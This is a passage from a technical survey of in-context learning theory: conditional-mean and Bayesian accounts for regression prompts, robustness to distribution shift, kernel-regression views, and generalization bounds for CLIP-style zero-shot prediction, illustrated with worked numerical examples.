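This bound accounts for the shift in wording and grows only linearly with it, but the factor $R$ can make the term very large. For a prompt of five examples with a probability of $10^{-60}$, the term exceeds 1, the largest possible error in a probability, unless $\eta$ is below about $10^{-61}$. The pre-training part of the bound has a similar weakness because it assumes a network whose width is on the order of the vocabulary size raised to the power of the document length plus one. For ten-token documents and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is more than $10^{51}$. Much of the problem with $R$ probably comes from the proof, which divides by the probability of the whole prompt. A transition that is equally rare under every concept therefore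 counts in full, although it would cancel in Bayes' rule.

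## The conditional-mean view of learning from examples in a prompt

The conditional-mean account is based only on the training loss and describes the predictor that minimizes it, without the Bayesian account's assumption that hidden concepts generate the training text. Theorists have mostly developed it for prompts made of numbers, using a set-up from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022). Each prompt comes from a new function, such as a linear one, and lists inputs with their labels before ending in an unlabeled query. Transformers that Garg and colleagues trained from scratch on such prompts learned to predict much like least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data.

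### The best prediction under squared error

Write $s=(S_n,x)$ for a prompt with $n$ examples and a query $x$, and $y$ for the label of the query. The model returns a number $M(s)$ and pays the squared error $(M(s)-y)^2$. Let $m(s)=\mathbb{E}[y\mid s]$ be the conditional mean, the average label that follows this prompt under the pre-training distribution. Adding and subtracting $m(s)$ inside the square gives

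$$\mathbb{E}\big[(M(s)-y)^2\mid s\big]=\big(M(s)-m(s)\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(y\mid s).$$

The cross term vanishes because $y-m(s)$ averages to zero. The variance doesn't depend on the model, so the loss is smallest when $M(s)=m(s)$. In training, the model predicts every label in the prompt in turn, and Ahuja and Lopez-Paz show that the conditional mean is optimal at all these positions at once.

For labels of 0 and 1, the conditional mean is the probability of a 1, so squared error and log loss have the same optimum. For other labels, the optimum under squared error gives only the mean of the label distribution. For example, if half the training tasks have slope 1 and half have slope $-1$, the best prediction under squared error for an input of 1, before any examples, is 0, which is wrong for every task.

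No hidden concept has come in so far, and the same reasoning later covers predictions that go through captions. But suppose there is one. Each prompt draws a task $\theta$ from a prior, and its labels are $f_\theta(x)$ plus noise that averages to zero. If the choice of inputs reveals nothing about the task, averaging first over the noise and then over the tasks gives

$$m(s)=\int f_\theta(x)\,p(\theta\mid S_n)\,d\theta.$$

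This is the posterior mean, the average of the posterior predictive distribution. The two accounts therefore agree on every prompt that the pre-training distribution covers. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, use the equality to split a model's error into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(M(s)-f_\theta(x))^2\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(M(s)-m(s))^2\big]}_{\text{Bayes gap}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f_\theta(x)\mid S_n)\big]}_{\text{posterior variance}}.$$

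Better pre-training can reduce only the Bayes gap. The posterior variance is the remaining uncertainty about the task, which only more examples in the prompt can reduce. Both terms are averages over tasks drawn from the prior, so the identity describes a typical user, not one with an unusual task.

### Least squares, ridge regression and the prior

In 2023 Ahuja and Lopez-Paz set out when this optimum coincides with a textbook method. The arguments were already known in statistics, as they acknowledge. Suppose the labels follow $y_i=w^\top x_i$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the coefficients $w$ come from a Gaussian prior with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. Stack the inputs of the examples as the rows of a matrix $X$ and their labels in a vector $\mathbf{y}$. The log posterior of $w$ is then, up to a constant,

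$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|Xw-\mathbf{y}\|^2-\frac12 w^\top\Sigma^{-1}w.$$

This is quadratic in $w$, so the posterior is Gaussian and its mean is at the peak. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by the query gives

$$m(s)=x^\top\big(X^\top X+\sigma^2\Sigma^{-1}\big)^{-1}X^\top\mathbf{y}.$$

If $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, this is ridge regression with penalty $\sigma^2$. As the noise goes to zero, the estimate approaches the ordinary least squares solution or, if there are too few examples to determine $w$, the shortest $w$ that fits them.

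For other choices of $\Sigma$, the limit can differ from least squares. Suppose two coefficients tend to be large together under the prior, and the prompt's inputs vary only in the first coordinate. The shortest fit sets the second coefficient to zero, but the conditional mean makes it large when the first is large, because the prior correlates them. This helps if the user's tasks have the same correlation and hurts if they don't.

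The formula also depends on the Gaussian shape of the prior. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz prove that for other priors the formula still gives the best predictor among those linear in the query and in the labels, but a more flexible predictor may do better. For example, a prior that gives slopes of $1$ and $-1$ equal probability has the same mean and variance as a standard normal prior. With a noise variance of 1 and one example with input 1 and label 1, ridge regression predicts 0.5 for another input of 1. The exact conditional mean is about 0.76, because a label of 1 makes the slope of $1$ about seven times as likely as the slope of $-1$.

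More generally, when pre-training uses a finite list of tasks, the optimal prediction is a weighted average of those tasks' predictions. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) uses this predictor and ridge regression as the two Bayes-optimal references for linear prompts. They differ greatly on an unfamiliar task. If the prior contains only the slopes $1$ and $-1$, the weighted average for an input of 1 never exceeds 1, even if a hundred examples point to a slope of 3. Ridge regression would approach 3 with enough examples. Which of the two a trained transformer resembles depends on the diversity of its training tasks.

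### A task far from the prior mean

Even the exact optimum can serve a particular user badly. Let every input be 1, so that a task is a single number $\theta$ and each label is $\theta$ plus noise. Let the prior for $\theta$ be $N(0,1)$ and the noise variance 1. The ridge formula reduces to

$$m(s)=\frac{y_1+\dots+y_n}{n+1}.$$

That is what the plain average would be if the prompt contained one extra label equal to 0. Now suppose the user's task has $\theta=3$, three standard deviations from the prior mean. The expected estimate is $3n/(n+1)$, which is too low by $3/(n+1)$. The variance of the estimate is $n/(n+1)^2$, and adding the squared bias gives a mean squared error of

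$$\frac{9+n}{(n+1)^2}.$$

The plain average has no bias, and its error is $1/n$.

| Examples | Expected estimate | Shortfall | Squared error, conditional mean | Squared error, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 2.70 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 99 | 2.97 | 0.03 | 0.0108 | 0.0101 |

More pre-training on the same distribution would not help this user, because the model is already the exact minimizer. Adding examples to the prompt does help, and with 99 examples the two methods perform almost equally well.

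The conditional mean shrinks the plain average because doing so reduces error for most tasks in the prior. It has lower expected error than the plain average whenever $\theta^2<2+1/n$, which at nine examples holds for about 85% of the tasks. Averaged over the prior, its error is $1/(n+1)$, or 0.10 at nine examples. The posterior variance has the same value regardless of the labels, so a model that reported its uncertainty would report 0.10 to the user whose real expected error is 0.18.

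Noisier training tasks strengthen the pull, as Zhao notes. With a noise variance of 4, the denominator becomes $n+4$, and the expected estimate after nine examples drops from 2.7 to about 2.1.

### Prompts that pre-training never produces

A task with $\theta=3$ is rare under this prior, but pre-training could produce any list of labels, so the conditional mean always exists. However, every pre-training input is 1, so a prompt that asks about an input of 2 has probability zero, and the loss doesn't determine the answer. One predictor might ignore the query and return $\sum y_i/(n+1)$, while another multiplies that number by the query. They agree on every training prompt, and both attain the lowest possible loss. But if nine labels add up to 27 and the query is 2, the first returns 2.7 and the second returns 5.4.

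The two accounts can differ here. A statistician who assumes that labels follow $\theta x$ can compute the posterior mean for an input of 2, because the assumption covers inputs that never occurred in training. The training data can't supply this assumption, so a network's prediction for that input depends on its architecture and training procedure instead.

Bayes' rule has its own problem with zero probabilities. Tong and colleagues give the example of a user of Indian English who writes "please revert with the numbers", meaning "reply". If pre-training paired that instruction with undoing a change but never with replying, the posterior probability of replying is zero, and no number of examples can raise it. If pre-training paired it with no task at all, the posterior is zero divided by zero.

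They use a transformer to supply the missing number. They draw a straight line from a familiar instruction to the unfamiliar one in the space of token embeddings, the vectors the network uses to represent words. They assume that the evidence the instruction gives for each task changes smoothly along this line and stays finite. The unfamiliar instruction then shifts the odds between tasks by a fixed factor, which the examples overcome exponentially fast. But if every example has its own unfamiliar instruction, the factors multiply and may cancel the evidence from the examples. This is one possible extension of Bayes' rule, and a separate error term still accounts for how far a real model departs from it.

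Tong and colleagues also tested a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, on three-digit addition with the wrong operator sign in the examples. When the sign was always ×, the probabilities of the correct digits settled as the number of examples grew toward 50. When the sign varied from one example to the next, the probabilities kept jumping. The model has surely seen all these signs in many contexts, and the researchers don't claim that the prompts had zero probability, so the experiment is an analogy to the theorem rather than a test of it.

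### How trained networks handled shifted prompts

In their tests of covariate shift over prompts, Ahuja and Lopez-Paz compared transformers of 12 and 16 layers with a simpler network that processes each example separately, averages the results and then combines the average with the query. This network suits the task because the order of the examples affects neither its output nor the optimum. The transformers still came closer to the optimum on prompts like those in training.

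The training inputs had ten coordinates, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The mild shift moved the mean of every coordinate from 0 to 2, and the transformers handled it better. The severe shift moved the mean to 4, and both kinds of network failed. A network's rank on familiar prompts did not predict its rank on shifted ones.

A normal density is positive everywhere, so these prompts don't have probability zero, and the exact conditional mean would have handled both shifts without loss. But for each input in the prompt, the density is $e^{-20}$ of its peak, about two billionths, at the center of the mild shift, and $e^{-80}$ at the center of the severe shift. What a network does there hardly affects the training loss. The failures are therefore approximation error, and they are evidence against the idea that the transformers had learned least squares as a general procedure.

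Later work mostly agrees. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) reports that transformers trained for in-context least squares failed once the prompt distribution shifted. Their behavior tracked spectral features of the training data, which looks more like memorization than running an algorithm. *SSA* (2025) changed the tasks instead of the inputs. Its models were trained on linear functions with standard normal coefficients, and their errors rose sharply on functions with more widely spread coefficients, whether or not the models had layers besides attention.

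By contrast, Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove robustness to certain shifts between the prior and the test tasks, and in their experiments the error was nearly the same with and without the shift. The results are compatible because their theory covers test tasks within a bounded chi-squared divergence of the prior, and for normal coefficients, doubling the variance already makes that divergence infinite.

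### In-context prediction as kernel regression

The ridge formula is specific to linear tasks with numerical inputs. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, look for a counterpart in language. Kernel regression predicts with a weighted average of the labels,

$$\hat y=\frac{\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i K(x,x_i)},$$

where the kernel $K$ measures how similar the query is to each example. If a new film review has similarity 3 to one positive review and 1 to each of two negative ones, the prediction is 60% positive.

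Like Xie and colleagues, Han and colleagues model text with hidden Markov models, where a matrix $T_x$ represents the effect of a passage $x$ on the hidden state. Their kernel measures the similarity of two inputs by comparing their matrices, rescaled by the inverse of the matrices' covariance in pre-training text. Similarity therefore depends on the pre-training distribution. They prove that with enough examples, kernel regression ranks the most probable answer under Bayes' rule first, with high probability. The theorem requires that tasks be distinguishable and that a task's text differ only to a limited extent from pre-training text as a whole.

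This result is attractive because a network could plausibly implement it. Exact inference in a hidden Markov model takes a longer chain of matrix multiplications with every added example, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A single attention layer computes a weighted average, and earlier layers could prepare the representations of the inputs.

Han and colleagues looked for signs of this in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, as it classified the sentiment of film reviews. Attention concentrated on the labels of the examples, as well as on the latest words and the start of the prompt. They then averaged the labels directly, using the attention weights of each head, one of the 16 parallel units in a layer. Some heads in layers 16 to 21 of 28 reproduced the model's answer up to 89.2% of the time and the true label up to 86.4% of the time. These figures are suggestive, but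 they are the best among 448 heads. GPT-J was right 89.6% of the time, so a head with 86.4% accuracy would agree with it on about 79% of reviews even if their errors were unrelated.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that kernel regression also fails to explain two known facts. It ignores the order of the examples, which affects real models, and random labels should ruin its predictions, but they do little harm in practice. The result is also about long prompts. In the example with $\theta=3$, where all inputs are the same, kernel regression would weight every label equally and return the plain average, without the pull toward the prior mean that matters with few examples.

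A Gaussian process is a prior over functions defined by a kernel, and its posterior mean keeps this pull. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Gaussian processes as a benchmark for language models. It prompts the models with examples from functions with a known kernel, then tests which kernel best explains their predictions and whether further training can change that kernel.

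### Learning the conditional mean from finite data

The optimum assumes unlimited training data. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation*, study how close a model can get to it with $T$ training tasks. Each task is a prompt with a fixed number of labeled examples and a query from one of several classes, and the model estimates the probability of each class given the prompt. These probabilities are again a conditional mean, here of a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere.

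They measure the error by KL divergence, with a cap on the log ratio so that a single near-zero prediction can't make it infinite. Their general bound adds up the error of the best network in the class, the shortfall from imperfect optimization, and a term that grows with the complexity of the class and shrinks with $T$. For transformers of suitable size, if optimization succeeds and the true probabilities are not too often close to zero, the error falls at the rate

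$$T^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $\beta$ measures how smoothly the true probabilities vary with the prompt, and $d$ is the number of numerical entries in the whole prompt. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this rate for all functions of that smoothness. Plain feed-forward networks reach it too, so nothing in the result depends on attention.

The rate is very slow for prompts of realistic size. With eight features, two classes and four examples, $d$ is 50. If $\beta=2$, halving the error then takes about 11,600 times as many tasks, and with nine examples it takes 67 million times as many. The bound comes from treating the prompt as one long, unstructured vector. Wakayama and Suzuki use the fact that the order of the examples doesn't matter. For a simplified transformer that averages over the examples, this gives a rate whose exponent depends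 on the dimension of a single example. They also trained an ordinary GPT-2-style model on a mixture of linear and nonlinear regression tasks, and its Bayes gap shrank with more and longer training prompts.

Liu and colleagues draw their test prompts from the pre-training distribution, so their bound does not cover distribution shift. Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?*, allow for such shift. They train a transformer on simulated datasets to estimate quantities such as the average effect of a treatment, and show that the posterior mean and covariance minimize their loss. If the user's populations have a bounded chi-squared divergence from the simulated ones, the number of simulated datasets needs to grow only slightly faster than $K^2$, where $K$ is the complexity of the prior.

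For one fixed population, which has an infinite divergence from the prior, their guarantee requires about $\exp(CK^2\log n)$ datasets, where $n$ is the size of the user's sample and $C$ is a constant. Even with $C=1$, a complexity of $K=5$ and a sample of $n=100$ would require about $10^{50}$ datasets. The user with $\theta=3$ is an example of this case. The posterior mean for that user is well defined, but training rarely produces samples like the user's.

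The exponential requirement applies to a guarantee that covers every network that nearly minimizes the training loss, even the worst one. Actual networks can do much better. Yan and colleagues tested their transformer on a benchmark built from a trial with premature infants, whose data did not come from the simulator. Its mean absolute error was 0.055, compared with 0.069 for the best of the eight other methods.

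## The conditional-mean view of prediction without labelled examples

The regression prompts in the last section listed inputs with their labels, but people also use prompts to classify things without labeled examples. The best-known case is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. It sorts photographs into classes that the user describes in words. On ImageNet, a benchmark with about 1,000 classes, CLIP raised the accuracy of classification without labeled examples from 11.5% to 76.2%.

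### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP consists of an image encoder $\alpha$ and a text encoder $\beta$, which turn an image or a caption into a vector of $d$ numbers. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned images from the internet. *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Pre-training and Multimodal Generative AI* (Oko, Lin and colleagues, 2025) formulates this training as a task in which the model gets an image, its own caption and $K-1$ captions of other images, and must pick out the right caption. The loss is the negative log of the probability the model gives to that caption. A second loss term does the same with one caption and $K$ images. The loss falls as the inner product $\langle\alpha(x),\beta(z)\rangle$ becomes large for an image $x$ and its own caption $z$, and small for mismatched pairs.

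To classify an image, the user turns each class into a caption, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose caption gives the largest inner product with the image. With $m$ prompts $z_1^y,\dots,z_m^y$ for each class $y$, the rule averages over them:

$$\hat y(x)=\arg\max_{y}\ \frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\big\langle\alpha(x),\beta(z_k^y)\big\rangle.$$

With its weights frozen and no labeled images from the user, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labeled photographs.

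The model can link an image to a label only through captions. Pre-training links images to captions, and the user's prompts link captions to labels. Either link can be wrong for the user's purpose, and captions may omit some of what an image shows.

### Three distributions and two predictors

Mehta and Harchaoui (2025), in *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, describe this situation with three random variables: an image $X$, a label $Y$ and a caption $Z$. Each distribution involved covers only two of them.

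| Distribution | Covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training distribution $Q$ | Images and captions | The captioned images in the training data |
| Prompt distribution $\rho$ | Labels and captions | The captions the user writes for each class |
| Evaluation distribution $P$ | Images and labels | The test on which the user judges the classifier |

A function $r$ turns labels into numbers. If the user wants to tell wolves from dogs, $r$ can be 1 for a wolf and 0 for a dog. (With more classes, there is one such function per class.) Someone with unlimited labeled images could compute the direct predictor,

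$$\eta_\star(x)=\mathbb{E}_P[r(Y)\mid X=x],$$

which is the best prediction under squared error, by the argument of the last section. A CLIP user has to go in two stages instead:

$$g_\rho(z)=\mathbb{E}_\rho[r(Y)\mid Z=z],\qquad \eta_\rho(x)=\mathbb{E}_Q[g_\rho(Z)\mid X=x].$$

Here $g_\rho(z)$ is the average label that the prompts attach to the caption $z$, and the indirect predictor $\eta_\rho(x)$ averages $g_\rho$ over the captions that the image $x$ might have had in the pre-training data. Both are conditional means. The prompts affect $\eta_\rho$ only through $g_\rho$, so how often the user writes each caption does not change $\eta_\rho$, although it does affect methods that estimate $\eta_\rho$ through the information density.

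$\eta_\rho$ is an idealization of what CLIP does, since CLIP doesn't compute it explicitly. Mehta and Harchaoui show that for two equally common classes, predicting class 1 when $\eta_\rho(x)\ge\tfrac12$ amounts to an inner-product rule much like CLIP's if the vectors are long enough and the user's captions have nearly the same distribution as the pre-training captions. But the encoders in this result come from a mathematical decomposition of $Q$ instead of from CLIP's loss, and the inner product weights its coordinates unequally.

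### When the detour costs nothing

Suppose that a single joint distribution $P$ covers images, labels and captions. Averaging over the label in two steps gives

$$\eta_\star(x)=\mathbb{E}_P\big[\,\mathbb{E}_P[r(Y)\mid X,Z]\;\big|\;X=x\big].$$

If the image and the label are independent given the caption, the inner average depends only on the caption and equals $g_P(z)=\mathbb{E}_P[r(Y)\mid Z=z]$. The direct predictor is then the average of $g_P$ over the image's captions. The indirect predictor returns the same average if the prompts are right and the captions follow $Q$.

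This condition says that the image and label are independent given the caption. Theories of few-shot learning, where the user trains a small classifier on a few labeled examples, typically assume instead that the image and its second "view" (another version of the image, or a caption) are independent given the label. Mehta and Harchaoui find that unrealistic for captions, because a label as coarse as "cat" can't account for everything a picture and its caption share. If the caption mentions a red sofa, the picture probably shows one. These few-shot theories also tend to treat the user's labels as hidden classes in the pre-training data, which implies that the test images are distributed like the images on the internet.

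### The unobserved caption

Test images usually have no captions, so the joint distribution $P$ contains a variable that nobody observes. Mehta and Harchaoui call this the latent caption model. They make one substantial assumption about it, which is that captions given an image follow the same law in evaluation as in pre-training:

$$P_{Z\mid X=x}=Q_{Z\mid X=x}\quad\text{for almost every evaluation image }x.$$

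Images may appear at different frequencies in the user's test than on the internet. The test can have a far higher proportion of wolf photographs, for example, and captions about wolves will then be more common too. But how people would caption any given photograph must stay the same.

Since the captions are imaginary, a joint distribution that satisfies the assumption is easy to construct, as long as $Q$ specifies captions for the user's images. One can draw an image and its label from $P$, then draw a caption from $Q$ based only on the image. Mehta and Harchaoui give this construction and describe it as the least desirable case for prediction through captions, because the caption adds no information about the label beyond what the image provides. In this case, even with perfect prompts, the indirect predictor replaces $\eta_\star(x)$ with an average of $\eta_\star$ over all the images that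 could have shared a caption with $x$.

The assumption becomes restrictive when the captions are real. A wildlife agency may have field notes for its photographs, written by biologists who mention tail shape and gait. Using those notes as prompts gives the right relation between notes and species, but CLIP learned the relation between photographs and the captions people write on the internet. The two stages then use different kinds of caption, so the theorem that follows doesn't apply.

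### Residual dependence and prompt bias

To measure what the image still tells about the label when the caption is $z$, compare the joint distribution of image and label with the product of their separate distributions:

$$S_z(x,y)=\frac{P(x,y\mid z)}{P(x\mid z)\,P(y\mid z)},\qquad I(X;Y\mid z)=\mathbb{E}_{P_{X\mid z}P_{Y\mid z}}\big[(S_z(X,Y)-1)^2\big].$$

$I(X;Y\mid z)$ is a chi-squared divergence. It is zero if the image adds nothing, and with two labels it can't exceed 1. Its average over captions is the residual dependence. The prompt bias is the mean squared difference between $g_\rho$ and $g_P$, again averaged over the captions of the evaluation images. Theorem 1 of Mehta and Harchaoui bounds the gap between the two predictors by the sum of these quantities, up to constants. With the constants from their appendix, and $B_r$ for the largest absolute value of $r$, it reads

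$$\mathbb{E}_{P_X}\big[(\eta_\rho(X)-\eta_\star(X))^2\big]\;\le\;2\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{P_Z}\big[(g_\rho(Z)-g_P(Z))^2\big]}_{\text{prompt bias}}+2B_r^2\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{P_Z}\big[I(X;Y\mid Z)\big]}_{\text{residual dependence}}.$$

The proof compares both predictors with a third, $\mathbb{E}_Q[g_P(Z)\mid X=x]$, which is what perfect prompts would give. Write $f(x,z)$ for the mean of $r(Y)$ given both the image and the caption. Because $Q$ and $P$ agree on captions given images, every average over captions can use $P$, and

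$$\eta_\rho(x)-\eta_\star(x)=\mathbb{E}_P\big[g_\rho(Z)-g_P(Z)\mid X=x\big]+\mathbb{E}_P\big[g_P(Z)-f(x,Z)\mid X=x\big].$$

The inequality $(a+b)^2\le 2a^2+2b^2$ separates the two parts and introduces the factors of 2. By Jensen's inequality, the square of the average in the prompt part is at most the average of the squares. Averaging over images then replaces the distribution of captions given an image with the overall distribution of captions, which gives the prompt bias.

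The other part begins the same way, with the square moved inside the average over captions. For a fixed caption, $S_z$ converts label frequencies given the caption into label frequencies given caption and image together, so

$$g_P(z)-f(x,z)=\mathbb{E}_{P_{Y\mid z}}\big[r(Y)\,(1-S_z(x,Y))\big].$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of this is at most $B_r^2$ times the mean of $(1-S_z)^2$. Averaging over the images that have caption $z$ gives $I(X;Y\mid z)$, and averaging over captions finishes the proof.

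For labels of 0 and 1, subtracting ½ from $r$ tightens the bound. It shifts all the predictors equally, so no error changes, but $B_r$ drops from 1 to ½ and the coefficient of residual dependence drops from 2 to ½. In the worst case, every caption fits wolves and dogs equally often and the photograph always determines the label. The residual dependence is then 1. Perfect prompts yield a prediction of ½ for every photograph, so the squared error is 0.25 and the bound is 0.5, which is not very loose here, unlike many of the Bayesian bounds.

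The theorem also makes weaker assumptions than multi-view redundancy, an earlier theory of few-shot learning. That theory compares a classifier with an ideal one that sees both image and caption, and it requires each to be nearly sufficient for the label on its own. Mehta and Harchaoui point out that both conditions hold exactly only if neither the image nor the caption predicts the label. They avoid this problem by comparing with the best predictor that sees only the image, which is also a fairer comparison for a user who has only images.

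### A toy world with two captions

A small example makes it possible to compute everything. Suppose that only two captions exist, $a$ ("an animal in the snow") and $b$ ("an animal howling"). Caption $a$ accounts for 80% of captions in both pre-training and evaluation, so $Q_Z=P_Z=(0.8,0.2)$. There is no residual dependence. Among animals with caption $a$, 20% are wolves, and with caption $b$, 90% are, so $g_P=(0.2,0.9)$. One particular photograph $x$ would get caption $a$ with probability 0.6 and $b$ with probability 0.4. The correct value for it is

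$$\eta_\star(x)=0.6\times0.2+0.4\times0.9=0.48,$$

and the best guess is class 0, a dog. Now suppose the user's prompts imply that 30% of the animals with caption $a$ are wolves and are right about $b$. The indirect predictor returns $0.6\times0.3+0.4\times0.9=0.54$, and the answer changes to a wolf. The prompt bias behind this mistake is only $0.8\times0.1^2=0.008$.

| Prompts | $g_\rho(a)$ | $g_\rho(b)$ | Prediction for $x$ | Answer | Prompt bias |
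|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.48 | Dog | 0 |
| Too high for $a$ | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.54 | Wolf | 0.008 |
| Correct captions for each class, but as many for wolves as for dogs | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.57 | Wolf | 0.013 |

The last row shows how easily such a bias can arise. In this world, 34% of the animals are wolves. The user draws captions for wolves and for dogs from the true distribution for each animal, but writes equally many of each, as is standard practice with CLIP. The prompts therefore imply that half of all animals are wolves. This label shift would do no harm on a test with equal numbers of wolves and dogs.

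The mistake in the middle row raises the error rate on photographs like $x$ by four percentage points, because class 1 is right for 48% of them and class 0 for 52%. Answers flip most easily where the two classes are nearly tied, and a flip there adds little error. Guarantees for classification allow a much larger increase. Mehta and Harchaoui show that the error rate exceeds the best possible one by at most twice the square root of the mean squared errors summed over classes. In the toy world, where the mean squared error is at most 0.008 for each class, this bound is $2\sqrt{0.016}$, or about 25 percentage points. Because of the square root, the prompt bias has to be tiny before the theorem guarantees much about accuracy.

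The toy world also shows that the prediction can be wrong when the assumption about captions fails. Suppose the prompts are still correct, but captions in the evaluation follow a different distribution, under which $x$ gets caption $a$ with probability 0.4 and $b$ with probability 0.6. The correct value is now $0.4\times0.2+0.6\times0.9=0.62$, which makes $x$ a wolf. CLIP learned the old probabilities, so the indirect predictor still returns 0.48. This is off by 0.14, even though prompt bias and residual dependence are both zero.

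### Finite data and different images

A real model has only an estimate $\hat\eta$ of the indirect predictor, made from $N$ captioned images and $M$ prompts. This adds an estimation error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_X}\big[(\eta_\star-\hat\eta)^2\big]\le 2\,\mathbb{E}_{P_X}\big[(\eta_\star-\eta_\rho)^2\big]+2\,\mathbb{E}_{P_X}\big[(\eta_\rho-\hat\eta)^2\big].$$

Mehta and Harchaoui study the case in which kernel methods estimate both stages. They don't claim that CLIP works like a kernel method. They chose these methods because the theory of their errors is far more developed than that of deep networks. If the methods can represent the true functions, the part of the error due to pre-training falls at a rate between $N^{-1/2}$ and $N^{-1}$, and the part due to prompts falls as

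$$M^{-(2\omega-1)/(2\omega+1)},$$

where $\omega>\tfrac12$ measures how smoothly the label depends on the caption. With $\omega=1$, halving the prompt part takes eight times as many prompts. More prompts drawn from the same $\rho$ reduce only this error and leave the prompt bias as it was.

These rates describe the error on the pre-training images, whereas the user cares about the evaluation images. Let $h=\eta_\rho-\hat\eta$. If no image is more than $B$ times as common in evaluation as in pre-training, then

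$$\mathbb{E}_{P_X}[h^2]=\mathbb{E}_{Q_X}\Big[h^2\,\frac{dP_X}{dQ_X}\Big]\le B\;\mathbb{E}_{Q_X}[h^2].$$

The paper's Lemma 14 has this ratio inverted, as $dQ_X/dP_X$, and the inequality fails under that condition. Suppose photographs of wolves make up 1% of the pre-training images and 50% of the test images, and the squared error is 0.1 on wolves and zero on everything else. The average error is 0.001 in pre-training and 0.05 on the test, which is 50 times as much and matches the value of $dP_X/dQ_X$ for wolves. The inverted ratio never exceeds 1.98, so the lemma as printed would bound the test error below 0.002.

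If the user's images include some that pre-training would never produce, no finite $B$ exists. An additive version still holds:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_X}[h^2]\le\mathbb{E}_{Q_X}[h^2]+\|h\|_\infty^2\,\mathrm{TV}(P_X,Q_X),$$

where $\|h\|_\infty$ is the largest error on any image. In the wolf example the total variation is 0.49 and the bound is 0.05, exactly the true value. But it doesn't shrink to zero with more pre-training data unless the largest error does too, and the pre-training loss offers no control over errors on images that never occur there.

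### A simulation with adjustable residual dependence

To test whether trained models follow the theory, Mehta and Harchaoui simulated data in which they could set the residual dependence. The "images" and "captions" were points in a plane, drawn from a Gaussian distribution that depended on a binary label. A parameter $\theta$ controlled the captions. At $\theta=0$, the image and the caption were related only through the label, and the indirect predictor performed at chance. As $\theta$ rose to 1, the residual dependence fell toward zero, while the relation between image and label stayed the same. The classes overlapped so much that even the direct predictor was right only about 68% of the time.

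They trained small encoders on 10,000 pairs, using CLIP's objective for some encoders and VICReg for others. VICReg pulls matching vectors together without contrasting them with mismatched ones. The prompts came from the true distribution of captions for each class, so there was no prompt bias. As the residual dependence approached zero, the exact indirect predictor and both kinds of trained model approached the direct predictor's accuracy.

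This supports the theory's central claim, and notably VICReg behaved the same way despite its very different objective. But the design changes more than one thing at a time, because raising $\theta$ also strengthens the connection between images and captions, which gives the encoders more to learn from. With the parameters given in the paper's appendix, a caption at $\theta=1$ identifies its class more than 99.9% of the time. The simulation therefore covers captions that almost state the label, like "a photo of a wolf" under a picture of one. It doesn't test the harder case in which captions are rich and closely tied to the images but omit the detail the user needs.

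### A theory with ideal prompts

Oko and colleagues developed their analysis independently at about the same time and emphasized pre-training. They argue that CLIP works because its encoders are approximately sufficient, meaning that an image's vector retains nearly all the information the image contains about its caption. They prove that the information lost is at most slightly more than the excess training loss, the amount by which CLIP's loss exceeds its minimum.

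Their classifier differs a little from CLIP's. For each class it draws $M$ captions from the true distribution of captions given that label, averages the exponentials of the scores, and multiplies by the true frequency of the class. With an ideal score and unlimited prompts, this gives exactly the indirect predictor for correct prompts. In the toy world it returns 0.48, because multiplying by the class frequencies undoes the bias from writing equally many prompts for each class. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average KL divergence from the true label probabilities to the classifier's is at most

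$$\text{(excess CLIP loss)}\times\Big(1+\frac CK\Big)+\frac{C\log(2/\delta)}{M}.$$

Averaging the exponentials of the scores and averaging the scores can favor different classes. The ideal score is the logarithm of the ratio between how often an image and a caption occur together and how often they would by chance. Suppose one class has two prompts with ratios of 4 and ¼, and another, equally common class has two prompts with ratios of 1.5. The averages of the exponentials are 2.125 and 1.5, which favors the first class. The averages of the logarithms are 0 and about 0.41, which favors the second. CLIP often works well with a single prompt per class, in which case the two methods agree, and Oko and colleagues suggest that the ratio varies little among the captions for one class. In their simulations, more prompts still helped.

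The bound has no term for residual dependence or prompt bias because its assumptions set both to zero. It assumes that image and label are independent given the caption, that the user samples from the true caption distribution, and that the test images come from the pre-training distribution. The constant $C$ also grows with the largest ratio of a pair's actual frequency to the frequency expected by chance, which could be very large for a caption that names one person on one occasion. As Mehta and Harchaoui say, the two theories are complementary. Oko and colleagues explain how low training loss leads to good predictions in the ideal case, while Theorem 1 bounds the error that remains when pre-training is perfect but the case isn't ideal.

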